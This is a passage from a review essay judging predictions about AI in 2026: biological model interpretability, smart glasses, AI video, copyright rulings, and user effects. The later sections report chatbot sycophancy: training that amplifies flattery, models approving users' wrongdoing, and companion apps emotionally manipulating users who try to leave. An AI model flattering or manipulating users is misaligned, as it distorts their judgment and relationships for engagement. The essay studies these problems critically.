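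Researchers use these terms differently. *From Classical Machine Learning to Emerging Foundation Models* (2025), a review of cancer research, reserves "late fusion" for systems that combine finished predictions, as in this example, and uses "intermediate fusion" for systems that combine the representations inside a model. Altman's "late fusion" seems to include systems that join the internal representations of separate models. Those systems can learn some interactions, so a result against averaging predictions isn't evidence against everything he meant.

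*Trimodal Deep Learning for Glioma Survival Prediction* (2026) compared the approaches directly, using tissue images, RNA data and MRI scans to predict how long people with a type of brain tumor would survive. With all three kinds of data, early fusion scored 0.854 and late fusion 0.804. With only tissue images and RNA, late fusion scored slightly higher, 0.817 to 0.806. Late fusion did poorly with all three partly because it gave them equal weight, although RNA was the most informative. The comparison using all three probably included at most 47 patients, since only 47 had both RNA data and MRI scans.

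Larger models don't show which approach is better either. *Central Dogma Transformer* (2026) describes a system that passes information between the outputs of separately trained DNA, RNA and protein models, in that order. Its developers can swap one of these models for another, much as Altman described. *CrossLLM-Mamba* (2026) criticizes late fusion for combining fixed descriptions of molecules, which can change shape when they meet. A third option is to train a very large model on one kind of data. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained only on DNA, but it also does well on RNA and protein tasks, according to *BioLangFusion* (2025). That paper joins smaller models because few researchers can afford one the size of Evo 2.

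The question is still not as clear as Altman hoped, so his hedged prediction did not come true. There might be no general answer, because the better design seems to depend on the amount of data, the kinds of data and the method of joining them.

### What attention can reveal about a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 common kinds, so biologists can write a protein as a text in an alphabet of 20 letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these texts by predicting hidden letters. As it does so, it calculates how much each amino acid should influence its representation of every other one. These weights are called attention, and a table of them is an attention map:

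attention from i to j = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here q_i and k_j are lists of d numbers that the model computes for amino acids i and j. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole protein, so the weights from each amino acid add up to 1.

Nayar, Tartici and Altman (2025), in *Paying attention to attention*, used these maps to look for important amino acids in 20,085 human proteins. They ran the proteins through ESM-2, a model with 33 layers, and averaged the maps within each layer. Then they added up how much attention each amino acid received and divided by the highest total. An invented protein with three amino acids shows the calculation:

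| | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| From 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| From 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Total received | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Divided by the highest total | 0.19 | 1 | 0.24 |

The second amino acid stands out. For each real protein, the researchers chose the layer with the sharpest drop between high and low values and called the amino acids above that drop high-attention sites. Ninety percent of proteins had one to nine of these sites.

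In the family of trypsin, an enzyme that cuts up other proteins during digestion, one high-attention site lies on the active site, where the chemical reaction takes place. Another comes just before a sequence that helps shape the pocket around the active site. Across all proteins with known active sites, 40.9% of high-attention sites were within 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometers) of an active site, compared with 3.8% of randomly chosen positions.

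Random positions are a weak baseline because active sites tend to stay the same as a protein family evolves. A comparison with other conserved positions would be a harder test. But more than half of the high-attention sites are at positions that vary a lot within the family, so the method does more than find conserved positions.

Nayar and colleagues don't claim that these sites determine the model's decisions. *Transformer models in genomics* explains that such caution is needed because attention can follow chance correlations and doesn't establish cause and effect. A more direct test is to change one letter of the input and see how the prediction changes. Testing every such change in the human genome would take about nine billion runs, because it has about three billion letters, each with three possible replacements.

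### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people may be able to interpret. The largest example in biology comes from Biohub, a nonprofit research organization. In May, Biohub (2026) released ESMC, a protein language model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences.

The largest ESMC model represents each amino acid with 2,560 numbers. Any one of them can be involved in several unrelated concepts, so reading them individually reveals little. Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* describes networks that translate these numbers into a longer list, in which nearly every entry is zero. The most studied one works like this:

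1. An encoder turns the 2,560 numbers into scores for 16,384 features.
2. The network keeps the 64 highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original 2,560 numbers from those 64 scores.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the error as small as possible.

With x for the original numbers and x̂ for the rebuilt ones, this is:

f = TopK(W x + b), x̂ = V f + c, error = ‖x − x̂‖²

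Training adjusts W, V, b and c. Because only 0.4% of the features can be active at once, training favors features that each stand for one recognizable thing. Researchers then look at the proteins in which a feature is most active and try to work out what those proteins have in common, such as a place where zinc binds.

The developers choose the number of features, so it doesn't measure how many concepts there are in biology. A small network may have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one has separate features for zinc and calcium. The labels also need checking. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents wrote descriptions of all 16,384 features, including 2,984 for sites that bind other molecules and 1,189 for catalysis.

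Researchers can check features by comparing them with known biology. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* (Hou, Liu and Shen, 2025) compares them with 270 motifs, which are short patterns with a known function. It uses AUROC, the chance that a feature is more active at a random amino acid inside the motif than at one outside it. The best-matching feature for each motif had a median AUROC of 0.88, where guessing would give 0.5. With 40,960 features to choose from, some will match a short motif by luck, so the paper excludes motifs with fewer than 20 verified amino acids.

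### Hypotheses from inside the models

Interpretation is more valuable to science if it reveals something that biologists didn't already know. It may have done so with Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente that can help detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, applied a sparse autoencoder to the model. Nine features accounted for most of the model's success, and all were closely related to fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation, a chemical change to DNA, to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to the disease.

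They tested the idea with a simple statistical model that used only fragment lengths. After training on data from 81 people, it reached an AUROC of 0.78 on 25 people from a separate study, while a model based on methylation reached only 0.55. But with so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.78 runs from 0.56 to 0.95, or from nearly useless to excellent. Differences in how laboratories handled the blood might also affect fragment length. Goodfire acknowledges that the signal could come from data collection and that only experiments can establish a biological cause. Its claim on its *Life Sciences* page that this is the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model is therefore premature.

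Another hypothesis concerns the origin of neurons. In September, Science and Technology Daily reported on two models that compare cells from different species by their active genes. Sponges have no neurons, but one of their cell types, the choanocyte, resembled the neurons of worms and frogs. Sponge cells called "neuroid" were more like frog gland cells, so they may be involved in digestion instead. The article mentions no laboratory test of either idea.

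*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* used existing laboratory measurements of the effects of many mutations on proteins. The more positions at which a mutation silenced a feature in ESM-2, the more function the protein lost. This is good evidence that the features correspond to something real, but it explains earlier measurements and doesn't confirm a new discovery.

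Biohub's new experiments tested designs rather than interpretations. Its researchers used ESMFold2, which builds on ESMC, to design proteins that attach to five targets important in cancer and immunology. Between 36% and 88% of the small designs worked, depending on the target. Biohub also reports finding unrecorded links between gene-editing enzymes in distantly related species in its map of ESMC's features, but the successful designs are not evidence for those links. By early December, no published experiment had confirmed any of these new hypotheses.

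### Whether the features match real biology

*From Observation to Insight* (2026) objects that interpretability explains the model rather than the world, so if a model has learned a mistake from its data, even a perfect explanation of the model will only describe that mistake.

Some researchers had hoped that attention between genes in single-cell models would reveal which genes control others. *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, published in July, found that adding attention to simple measurements of individual genes did not improve predictions of the effects of disrupting a gene. An earlier version, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), concluded that attention mostly reflects which genes are active together. Two genes may both become active whenever a cell divides,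 even though neither controls the other.

Researchers can get stronger evidence by switching off a feature and measuring what changes elsewhere in the model. *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* did this and produced 1,142 predicted relationships that were consistent across different models. The method establishes cause and effect inside the models, but the predictions still need testing in real cells.

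Another problem is that when researchers test many hypotheses, some can pass by luck. *What topological and geometric structure do biological foundation models learn?* examined 141 hypotheses about the insides of such models. Even if all were false, about seven would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the study compared its results with what chance alone would produce.

Simpler methods can also work better. Evo 2's developers had found a feature that marks prophages, viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA* tested the feature on other genomes, and it worked well in some but gave many false signals in others. The feature scored 0.636 on average, while an ordinary classifier built on Evo 2 scored 0.680, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

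However, that classifier needs labeled examples of prophages. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) accepts that sparse autoencoders tend to do worse than methods trained on labels, but argues that they can find concepts nobody has labeled yet. It makes sense to find an idea with a sparse autoencoder and then test it with a simpler method, as Goodfire did.

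### Whether accurate predictions are enough

For some purposes, a good prediction needs no explanation. A researcher who wants a protein that attaches to a tumor can make 50 designs and keep the ones that work. AI can also make discoveries without anyone looking inside a model. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reported that about 950 AI agents had searched a huge DNA database and found a system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. But Anthropic's experts don't know what the system does, so biologists still have to explain it.

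*The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* goes too far in calling an accurate but unexplained model "at best, a statistical curiosity", since a model that led to a working drug would be much more than that. *Toward trustworthy virtual cells* is more convincing. It accepts that an opaque model can be useful, but asks for better explanations when researchers use it to claim that one thing causes another or to decide which treatments to pursue. Unlike an AI-written mathematical proof, which a computer can check line by line, a claim about what causes a disease needs an experiment, and a good explanation helps researchers choose which one to run.

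Altman correctly predicted more research into the insides of models. In 2026, researchers studied the insides of protein, DNA and single-cell models, and Biohub put a searchable map of 6.8 billion proteins online, with its features described in words. Nobody seems to have counted the studies, so the size of the increase over 2025 is unknown. Altman deserves modest credit because the trend was already well under way. *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020) had found that one part of a protein model directed 49% of its strongest attention to binding sites, and *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* had applied sparse autoencoders to protein models before he made the prediction.

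## New interfaces, AI video and effects on users

In the outlook, Landay also made three predictions about products for ordinary users: new interfaces beyond the chatbot, real uses for AI video and many more copyright disputes. Yang expressed a wish, rather than a prediction, about how AI affects its users, so the relevant questions are whether the problems she named grew in 2026 and whether anyone acted on them.

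### Interfaces beyond the chat window

Smart glasses are the clearest example of a new interface because research firms track shipments. With most models, the wearer asks questions aloud and hears answers through small speakers, and a camera lets the assistant process what the wearer is looking at. For example, a tourist can look at a menu and ask what is in a dish.

The research firm Omdia counted 4.2 million pairs of AI glasses shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, 127% more than a year earlier, according to *AI Glasses Put Captions in View as Global Shipments Reach 4.2 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026). Its rival Counterpoint, which uses a broader category, found growth of 263%, according to *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (Horne, 2026). In Counterpoint's data, 96% of the glasses had no display, and Meta made 94% of those.

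Much of this growth came before 2026. Shipments of glasses without a display in the first half of 2026 were 258% higher than in the first half of 2025 but only 22% higher than in the second half. For every 100 pairs shipped in the first half of 2025, companies shipped about 293 in the second half and 358 in the first half of 2026. The 22% rise is still impressive because the second half of 2025 included Christmas.

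Growth then seems to have slowed. KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries* reported signs of this in the third quarter at EssilorLuxottica, which makes Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. The company's wearables revenue rose 20%, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026), but that figure also includes glasses that help people hear.

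People near someone wearing smart glasses may not know a camera is recording them, and the European Data Protection Board has recommended clearer recording indicators. Schoon (2026) wrote in *As Android XR nears, smart glasses are only getting more popular* that months of backlash against Meta's glasses had not stopped people from buying them. Glasses running Google's Android XR software were close to launch at the time.

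Shipments don't show how often buyers use the AI. Someone may wear the glasses mainly to take photos or listen to music, and EconoTimes notes that the totals don't measure the use of live captions or translation.

AI has also spread through features in older programs. The video editor CapCut has more than 800 million monthly users, and AI runs several of its most popular features, such as removing a background or adding captions, according to Wallstreetcn's *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了*. Users press a button instead of writing a prompt. ChatGPT and Claude increasingly connect to people's email, calendars and documents. Google closed Project Mariner, an experimental agent that operated a web browser, in May 2026 and moved its abilities into larger products.

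Landay's prediction about interfaces came true, but he deserves little credit for it. He predicted only previews, and Meta had already been selling AI glasses for two years when he wrote.

### AI video after Sora

Landay thought AI video had not been very good in 2025. He changed his mind about its prospects after students in one of his classes used AI to make a video that would normally have needed actors and special locations. He said in Lynch's article that the result had some flaws but was "actually pretty good", and he expected video tools to take off in 2026.

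AI video tools had improved quickly. OpenAI showed its first Sora model in February 2024 and later compared it to GPT-1, an early language model that foreshadowed more capable ones. Google's Veo 3 added sound in May 2025. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced a model with synchronized dialogue and sound effects, along with an app for sharing clips that reached the top of Apple's App Store.

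OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, and the product shut down on 26 April. Wallstreetcn reported that downloads had been falling and that the service used enormous amounts of computing power every day. Generating video takes so much computing power because a ten-second clip at 24 frames a second contains 240 images that must be consistent with one another.

*Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) attributes OpenAI's closure of Sora to the cost of computing, although its headline suggests that OpenAI closed Sora because such apps are addictive. Altman did say that he had become "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora, and that he once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday.

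Work on AI video continued after Sora failed. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that Google and xAI kept developing their video models while OpenAI cut side projects that needed many servers, and that OpenAI now plans to bring Sora back. *Sora UK 2026* (Gray, 2026) lists other tools that still work in Britain, where users had missed out on Sora.

Professional use had begun before Landay made his prediction. In July 2025, Netflix said that it had used generative AI for a collapsing building in *The Eternaut*, an Argentine science fiction series, and that the scene took a tenth of the time that ordinary visual effects would have needed. This is only one scene, and the estimate is Netflix's own.

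The prediction about video was partly right. Ordinary people use AI to edit huge numbers of videos, and several companies still sell video generators. But the best-known product of late 2025 closed within seven months, and there is little public evidence of how much film and television companies used such tools in 2026.

### Copyright disputes

Landay expected the growth of AI video to bring more copyright disputes. In February 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind CapCut, released a video generator called Seedance 2.0, and users made realistic clips of Hollywood stars and characters. Disney sent ByteDance a letter demanding that it stop using Disney's characters, and ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. Disney had chosen to cooperate with OpenAI instead, agreeing in December 2025 to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora, which closed less than five months later.

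The most important court decisions were about text. In American law, fair use allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it someone copied and the effect on the market for the original. Quoting a paragraph of a novel in a review is usually fair use, because the review has a different purpose and nobody buys it in place of the novel.

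On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. ROSS Intelligence, a startup that closed in 2021, had built a search engine for legal questions to compete with Westlaw, which belongs to Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a court decision. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, explains how ROSS used them:

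1. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court decisions.
2. The contractor's writers took thousands of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes.
3. They labeled each passage as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The great ones were mostly those that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
4. ROSS trained its program on the memos to recognize which passages answer a question.

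The court held that copyright protects the 2,243 headnotes at issue and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use. ROSS used them for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's, advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw and won some of its customers.

The ruling leaves the question open for generative AI because ROSS's program only found passages in existing court decisions, which are free of copyright, and wrote no text of its own. A chatbot writes new text, and its developer can argue that answering questions or writing code serves a very different purpose from the novels and articles it was trained on. Chatbots also compete less directly with most novelists than ROSS did with Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the court was careful to say this was not a generative AI case, but that lawyers expect parties in other cases to test its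 reasoning almost immediately.

Interest groups disagree about the decision. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. The worry is justified for products that replace what they copied, such as a chatbot whose summaries of today's news may take readers from the newspapers it learned from. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. If a legal rule can be stated clearly in only two or three ways, a company that owned those sentences would in effect own the rule.

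Two federal judges in California had ruled on generative AI in June 2025. William Alsup decided that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its collection of pirated copies was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had too little evidence of harm to their sales. But he wrote that copying books to train AI would often be illegal, and he was concerned that AI could flood the market with competing books.

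Anthropic then settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1.5 billion of revenue in about eight days, so it can easily afford the settlement, but a startup could not.

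The suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, as Authors Alliance reported in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). A New York court is handling them together and is not bound by the Third Circuit's decision. Before that decision, the law firm Stevens & Lee predicted in *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* that a win for Thomson Reuters would help copyright holders in such cases and encourage AI companies to buy licenses.

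Landay's copyright prediction was partly right. Video caused a major new dispute, and courts made important decisions. But those decisions came in suits that began years earlier, and there is no count to show that 2026 brought "a lot more" disputes than 2025.

### How approval teaches a model to flatter

Yang worried about increasing sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. One cause is how developers train chatbots. They collect people's choices between two answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. Then they adjust the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

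Suppose people choose a flattering answer over a frank one 60% of the time. In the formula, the flattering answer then has a strength of 1.5 and the frank one a strength of 1. In an idealized version of the standard training method, the result is:

new odds of flattery = old odds × (1.5 / 1)^(1/β)

Here β sets how closely the chatbot has to stick to its earlier behavior. If it flattered users half the time before training, its odds of flattering them were 1. With β at 0.2, training raises those odds to 1.5^5, or about 7.6, so the chatbot flatters users 88% of the time. Without anyone asking for it, training has turned people's mild preference for flattery into a strong tendency in the chatbot.

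Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT much too agreeable. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

### An experiment on sycophancy

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and then measured how flattery affects people. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In every post, the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models still approved of the writer's behavior 51% of the time. They also approved of 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

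The study is best known for finding that AI approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% is probably a difference in percentage points, since it matches the average across the three datasets (48, 51 and 47). The figure also depends on the choice of posts, because people's approval rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design.

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. After eight rounds of conversation, those with the sycophantic chatbot felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers higher and were 13% more willing to use it again, so a developer who aims for satisfied users has little reason to make a chatbot franker.

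Warning labels may not help much. In another of the experiments, people trusted the same advice less when they believed it came from AI, but it influenced them just as much. Many participants called the flattering chatbots "objective" or "fair".

The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves rather than from flattery making them more sure. The experiments also measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not whether they apologized. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which were old by late 2026. The study is strong evidence that sycophancy was common and affects people's judgment, but it can't show whether newer models are better or worse.

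### AI companions and well-being

Estimates of how many people turn to AI for company depend on whether the question is about trying an AI companion or relying on AI for support. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, cites a Pew Research Center figure that only 12% turn to chatbots for emotional support or guidance.

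*Living with AI Companions*, which Yang co-wrote, followed users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. The team surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number who described them as some kind of companion rose from 173 to 217. This suggests that relationships with chatbots tend to deepen among people who keep using them, but the comparison leaves out those who quit.

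People who used chatbots more intensively at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. The size of this indirect link is the product of two standardized coefficients, which measure how much one quantity differs, in standard deviations, when another is one standard deviation higher:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

A person whose use was one standard deviation above average would therefore have well-being 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route, a very small difference. Causation could also run the other way, because people who become lonely may see friends less and chat with AI more. Zhang and colleagues measured time with others and well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell these explanations apart. More than 60% of the original participants didn't return, and they may have fared differently from those who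 did.

Randomized experiments can establish causes better. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is evidence against the idea that AI companions are always addictive, though people who seek out a companion may react differently from people assigned to one.

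Product design matters too. The same paper describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when a user tried to say goodbye, for example by making the user feel guilty for leaving. These messages kept people chatting longer, which reflects the focus on short-term engagement that Yang wanted developers to move beyond.

### Practice that never happens

Yang also worried about critical thinking and essential skills. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments across 1,222 people. The second is the most convincing because it fixed a flaw in the first, which had removed weak participants more often from the group without AI than from the group with it.

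In that experiment, everyone first solved three easy fraction problems alone. One group then worked on 11 problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, while the other worked without it. The researchers removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three final problems. Those who had used AI solved 71% of them, compared with 77% for the others. They also skipped more problems, but that difference was not statistically significant.

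How people used the AI seems to matter:

| How participants used the AI | Final problems solved |
|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 65% |
| For hints or explanations | 76% |
| Not at all | 89% |
| No AI available | 77% |

Participants chose how to use the AI, so the table doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores. People who ignored the AI may have been more motivated. But the groups had done about equally well on the first three problems, so differences in skill are a less likely explanation.

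The gap was larger in the reading comprehension experiment, where participants solved 76% of the final questions after using AI and 89% after working without it. However, all the sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, and the test followed immediately. Participants were also paid the same however well they did, so some may have lost interest when the AI was taken away. The results could be explained by people missing out on practice when AI gives them the answers, and they don't show that AI damages skills people already have.

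Longer studies in schools support the concern about practice. In a 2025 trial with about 1,000 high school students, described in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. The paper itself used records from a commercial learning platform and found that students had spent less time on math problems since ChatGPT came out and had learned less from them.

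AI that coaches students instead of giving answers avoids some of this harm, but its benefits are uncertain. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites one trial in which students learned more in less time from an AI tutor than in a class. In another, two-year trial, a coaching tutor brought only small gains, no larger than those from ordinary practice software. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support any claim about the whole population, because the experiments are small and cover particular settings, and the large datasets don't measure skills. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) adds that experiments have not yet established a lasting loss of skill.

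### Whether anyone acted

Lawmakers concentrated on the most serious dangers of companion chatbots. A California law in force since 1 January 2026 requires their operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The law could prevent some tragedies, but it doesn't limit flattery. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to also require that models be tested for sycophancy before release.

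Developers also made some changes. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which had a reputation for flattery, from ChatGPT, and some users who had become attached to the model protested. OpenAI's study mode, introduced in July 2025, guides students with questions, but students can turn it off. Liu and colleagues doubt that such features are enough while complete answers are so easy to get.

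Yang wanted developers to build long-term well-being into AI from the start, and they mostly did not. Most of the changes they made were limits or optional features added to finished products. Researchers, including Yang, did much of the work she had hoped for, and they now understand the problems better. Nobody seems to have repeated the same measurements from one year to the next, so it is unknown whether sycophancy or the loss of practice got worse in 2026.
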